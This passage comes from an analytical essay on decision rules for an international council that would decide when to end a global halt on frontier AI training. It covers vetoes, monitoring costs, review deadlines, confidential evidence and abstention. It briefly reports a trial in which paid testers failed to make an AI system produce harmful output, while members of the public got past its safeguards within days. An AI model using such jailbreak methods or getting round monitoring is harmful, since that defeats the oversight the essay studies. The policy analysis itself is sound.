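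A delay could be very valuable if researchers used it well. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast, but they show how a single holdout might benefit the nineteen states that want to end the halt.

The same model also supports the case against a holdout, because a state that blocked the end of a halt for three years could cause the halt to collapse. The longer a pause lasts, the less time a secret project needs to reach the frontier. The weaker of the model's two countries would need 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. With less warning, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than at least one of the countries gains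 from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, also warns against going too slowly. It considers the agreement's collapse the biggest risk of delay, and points to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades before the last one expired in 2026. But it allows a decade or two, far longer than the model's 18.9 months. Much of the difference comes from how many chips a cheat can use. The scenario assumes inspectors find 98.5 per cent of all chips, which leaves a secret project with 1.5 per cent, whereas the model's cheating country races at full speed. How long a holdout can safely block an end to the halt therefore depends largely on how well inspectors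 can find chips.

Active unanimity also lets any one state withhold its vote until the others give it something in return. The opponent could demand an unrelated trade concession, and so could the indifferent states, even though they don't object to the proposal. Finke expects that some actors may spend resources on keeping an agreement in place even after safe development becomes possible.

If the concessions demanded are too great, the fourteen can withdraw. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends, the veto would delay them only that long, and the halt would then bind just six states. A longer notice period strengthens the veto, but a government that feels trapped may cheat rather than wait.

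The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, gave a single state the opposite power. Any party could end the treaty for everyone after an initial term by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In the invented council, a similar rule would let one member end the halt even if the other nineteen wanted to keep it.

To avoid a permanent deadlock, Finke proposes giving the parties five years to agree on conditions for relaxing the halt. If they failed, they could agree to extend it by two years or end it. If they agreed on neither, the halt would presumably lapse, so any of the fourteen could end it by refusing an extension. Finke also suggests naming in advance a smaller group of states whose agreement would be enough. In the invented case, the outcome would depend on which states were in that group. A group of the states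 with the most chips would include the opponent and exclude the doubters.

The council could compromise by requiring both a minimum number of express yeses and the absence of objections. If it set the minimum at 16, the fourteen would have to persuade two more governments to say yes and persuade the opponent not to object. The indifferent states could supply both yeses, so the yes requirement would mostly test whether anyone cared enough to endorse the proposal. The compromise would protect the doubters less than unanimity does, but one slow ministry could no longer keep the halt in place by accident.

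Scher and colleagues mention one option that they leave out of their draft, which is to put locks on new chips. The chips would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their approval. This would be a strong safeguard against a state that left the agreement to race ahead with AI. It would also give each government whose approval was needed power over hospitals and banks that use the same chips for permitted work.

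### How long should the deadline be?

A deadline should leave time to test the evidence as well as to read the text. Finke describes a trial in which well-paid testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A 72-hour silence procedure, like the General Assembly's in 2020, could have ended before they found the flaw. A proposal to lift the halt might rest on similar tests, and two small states would need time to borrow the computing power and people to repeat them.

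But a 90-day deadline would use up about a sixth of the 18.9 months in the model above, and an opponent that could restart it with each new question could use up the rest. It would be sensible to copy Rule 37 at the Law of the Sea conference, which let the minority demand only one postponement on each question. The council could add a second period if its technical staff confirmed that new evidence was serious.

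Long review periods have good precedent, since governments normally have two years to object to technical amendments on ship safety. No precedent shows that 90 days, or any other period, is enough to judge whether a training method is safe. Lifting the halt and tightening it also call for different deadlines. Scher and colleagues give a government five days to answer a concern about cheating, which suits an emergency but would be reckless for lifting the halt.

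### Public reasons and confidential doubts

Published reasons would help the council tell a safety objection from a grievance. They would also show how much evidence supports the majority. Suppose a test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and the council starts with even odds that the method is safe. If all sixteen members ran independent tests, and the fourteen supporters found nothing wrong while the two doubters found a problem, the odds that the method is safe are about 26,000 to 1. If the fourteen supporters all relied on a single test by the developer, the same vote leaves odds of 7 to 3 that the method is unsafe. I would therefore ask both supporters and objectors for their reasons.

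One argument against compulsory publication is that it could compromise security. A detailed account of how a model failed might help somebody build a dangerous one, and intelligence agencies will not publish their sources. Another is that it favors powerful states. A small state that publishes its doubts has to defend them against the larger state that protects it, while a large state can hire people to write a plausible justification for almost any position.

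There is little precedent for requiring states to give reasons. UN members often explain their positions voluntarily, and the UN's cybersecurity working group published compilations of their written statements. The closest precedent is in treaties that require a departing state to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea gave reasons for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. They did not convince many of the other parties, but it left anyway.

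A confidential channel would suit the two doubters better. They could send their results to the council's technical staff, who would repeat the tests and publish the findings without naming the source. The International Atomic Energy Agency already receives intelligence from member states under confidentiality rules, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would let whistleblowers report violations anonymously. Those channels are for evidence of violations, so using one for doubts about lifting a restriction would be new.

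The opponent could abuse the channel by sending false alarms. Finke raises a similar worry about tying the end of a halt to an accident-free record, because someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident. The staff should therefore act only on results they can reproduce. The doubters' protector might still guess where the results came from, especially if few states have laboratories that could produce them. Even so, confidential evidence could delay a decision without anyone having to object, which is the most useful thing the council could offer a dependent state.

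### What the chair may decide

A chair who can declare consensus over an objection can end the halt almost alone. The simplest safeguard is to count any written objection that reaches the secretariat before the decision, even if the chair doesn't see a member objecting in the room. The council could also wait two weeks before any ruling takes effect and let any three members demand a roll call during that time. The delay matters because a training run that starts within an hour of the ruling is much harder to undo than a decision on climate finance.

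Rules for reserve votes need the same care. Ebo and Prizeman note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences have never defined what it means to exhaust all efforts at consensus, which leaves the judgement largely to the president. Under the rules for meetings on the nuclear ban treaty, the president may also move to a vote to reach a decision before the session ends. These meetings have decided everything by consensus so far, so no president has used this provision. When the decision is whether to lift a halt, a lack of time in the session would be a bad reason to stop seeking agreement.

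Chairs have sometimes saved years of work by overriding a single objector. If strict limits on the chair rule this out, the majority may leave the council. A narrower exception, modelled on the OSCE's "consensus minus one", would remove a state's power to block if it had clearly and seriously violated the halt. This would deal with the worst kind of objector, a state that wants the others to keep to the halt while it trains AI in secret.

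The council would need a way to establish the violation without the accused state's consent, but the draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't provide one. It requires consensus in the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

### May an abstaining state train?

Under the EU's rule, an abstaining state need not apply a decision. If the decision grants a permission, the rule does not make clear whether the abstaining state may use it.

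If abstainers may not train, abstaining shows that a government will give something up for its doubts. The three indifferent states and the two doubters might accept this, since they probably had no plans for large training runs. The opponent almost certainly would not. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a calibration in which a competitor six months behind takes about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. An opponent with a similar lead would lose it by abstaining, so it would veto the proposal instead, and constructive abstention would fail in the one case that mattered.

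If abstainers may train, the opponent has less reason to veto. But it can then warn that training is unsafe and immediately start training itself. Its warning would carry little weight, and more states would be training.

The EU cases don't settle the question, because the abstainers there were avoiding something they disliked. Cyprus did not want to send judges to Kosovo, then or later. A workable rule might keep abstainers under the halt until they accept the decision in writing, including its inspections and safety conditions. A state that opposed ending the halt could then abstain without permanently losing its lead, but it would have to formally agree to the decision before it could train.
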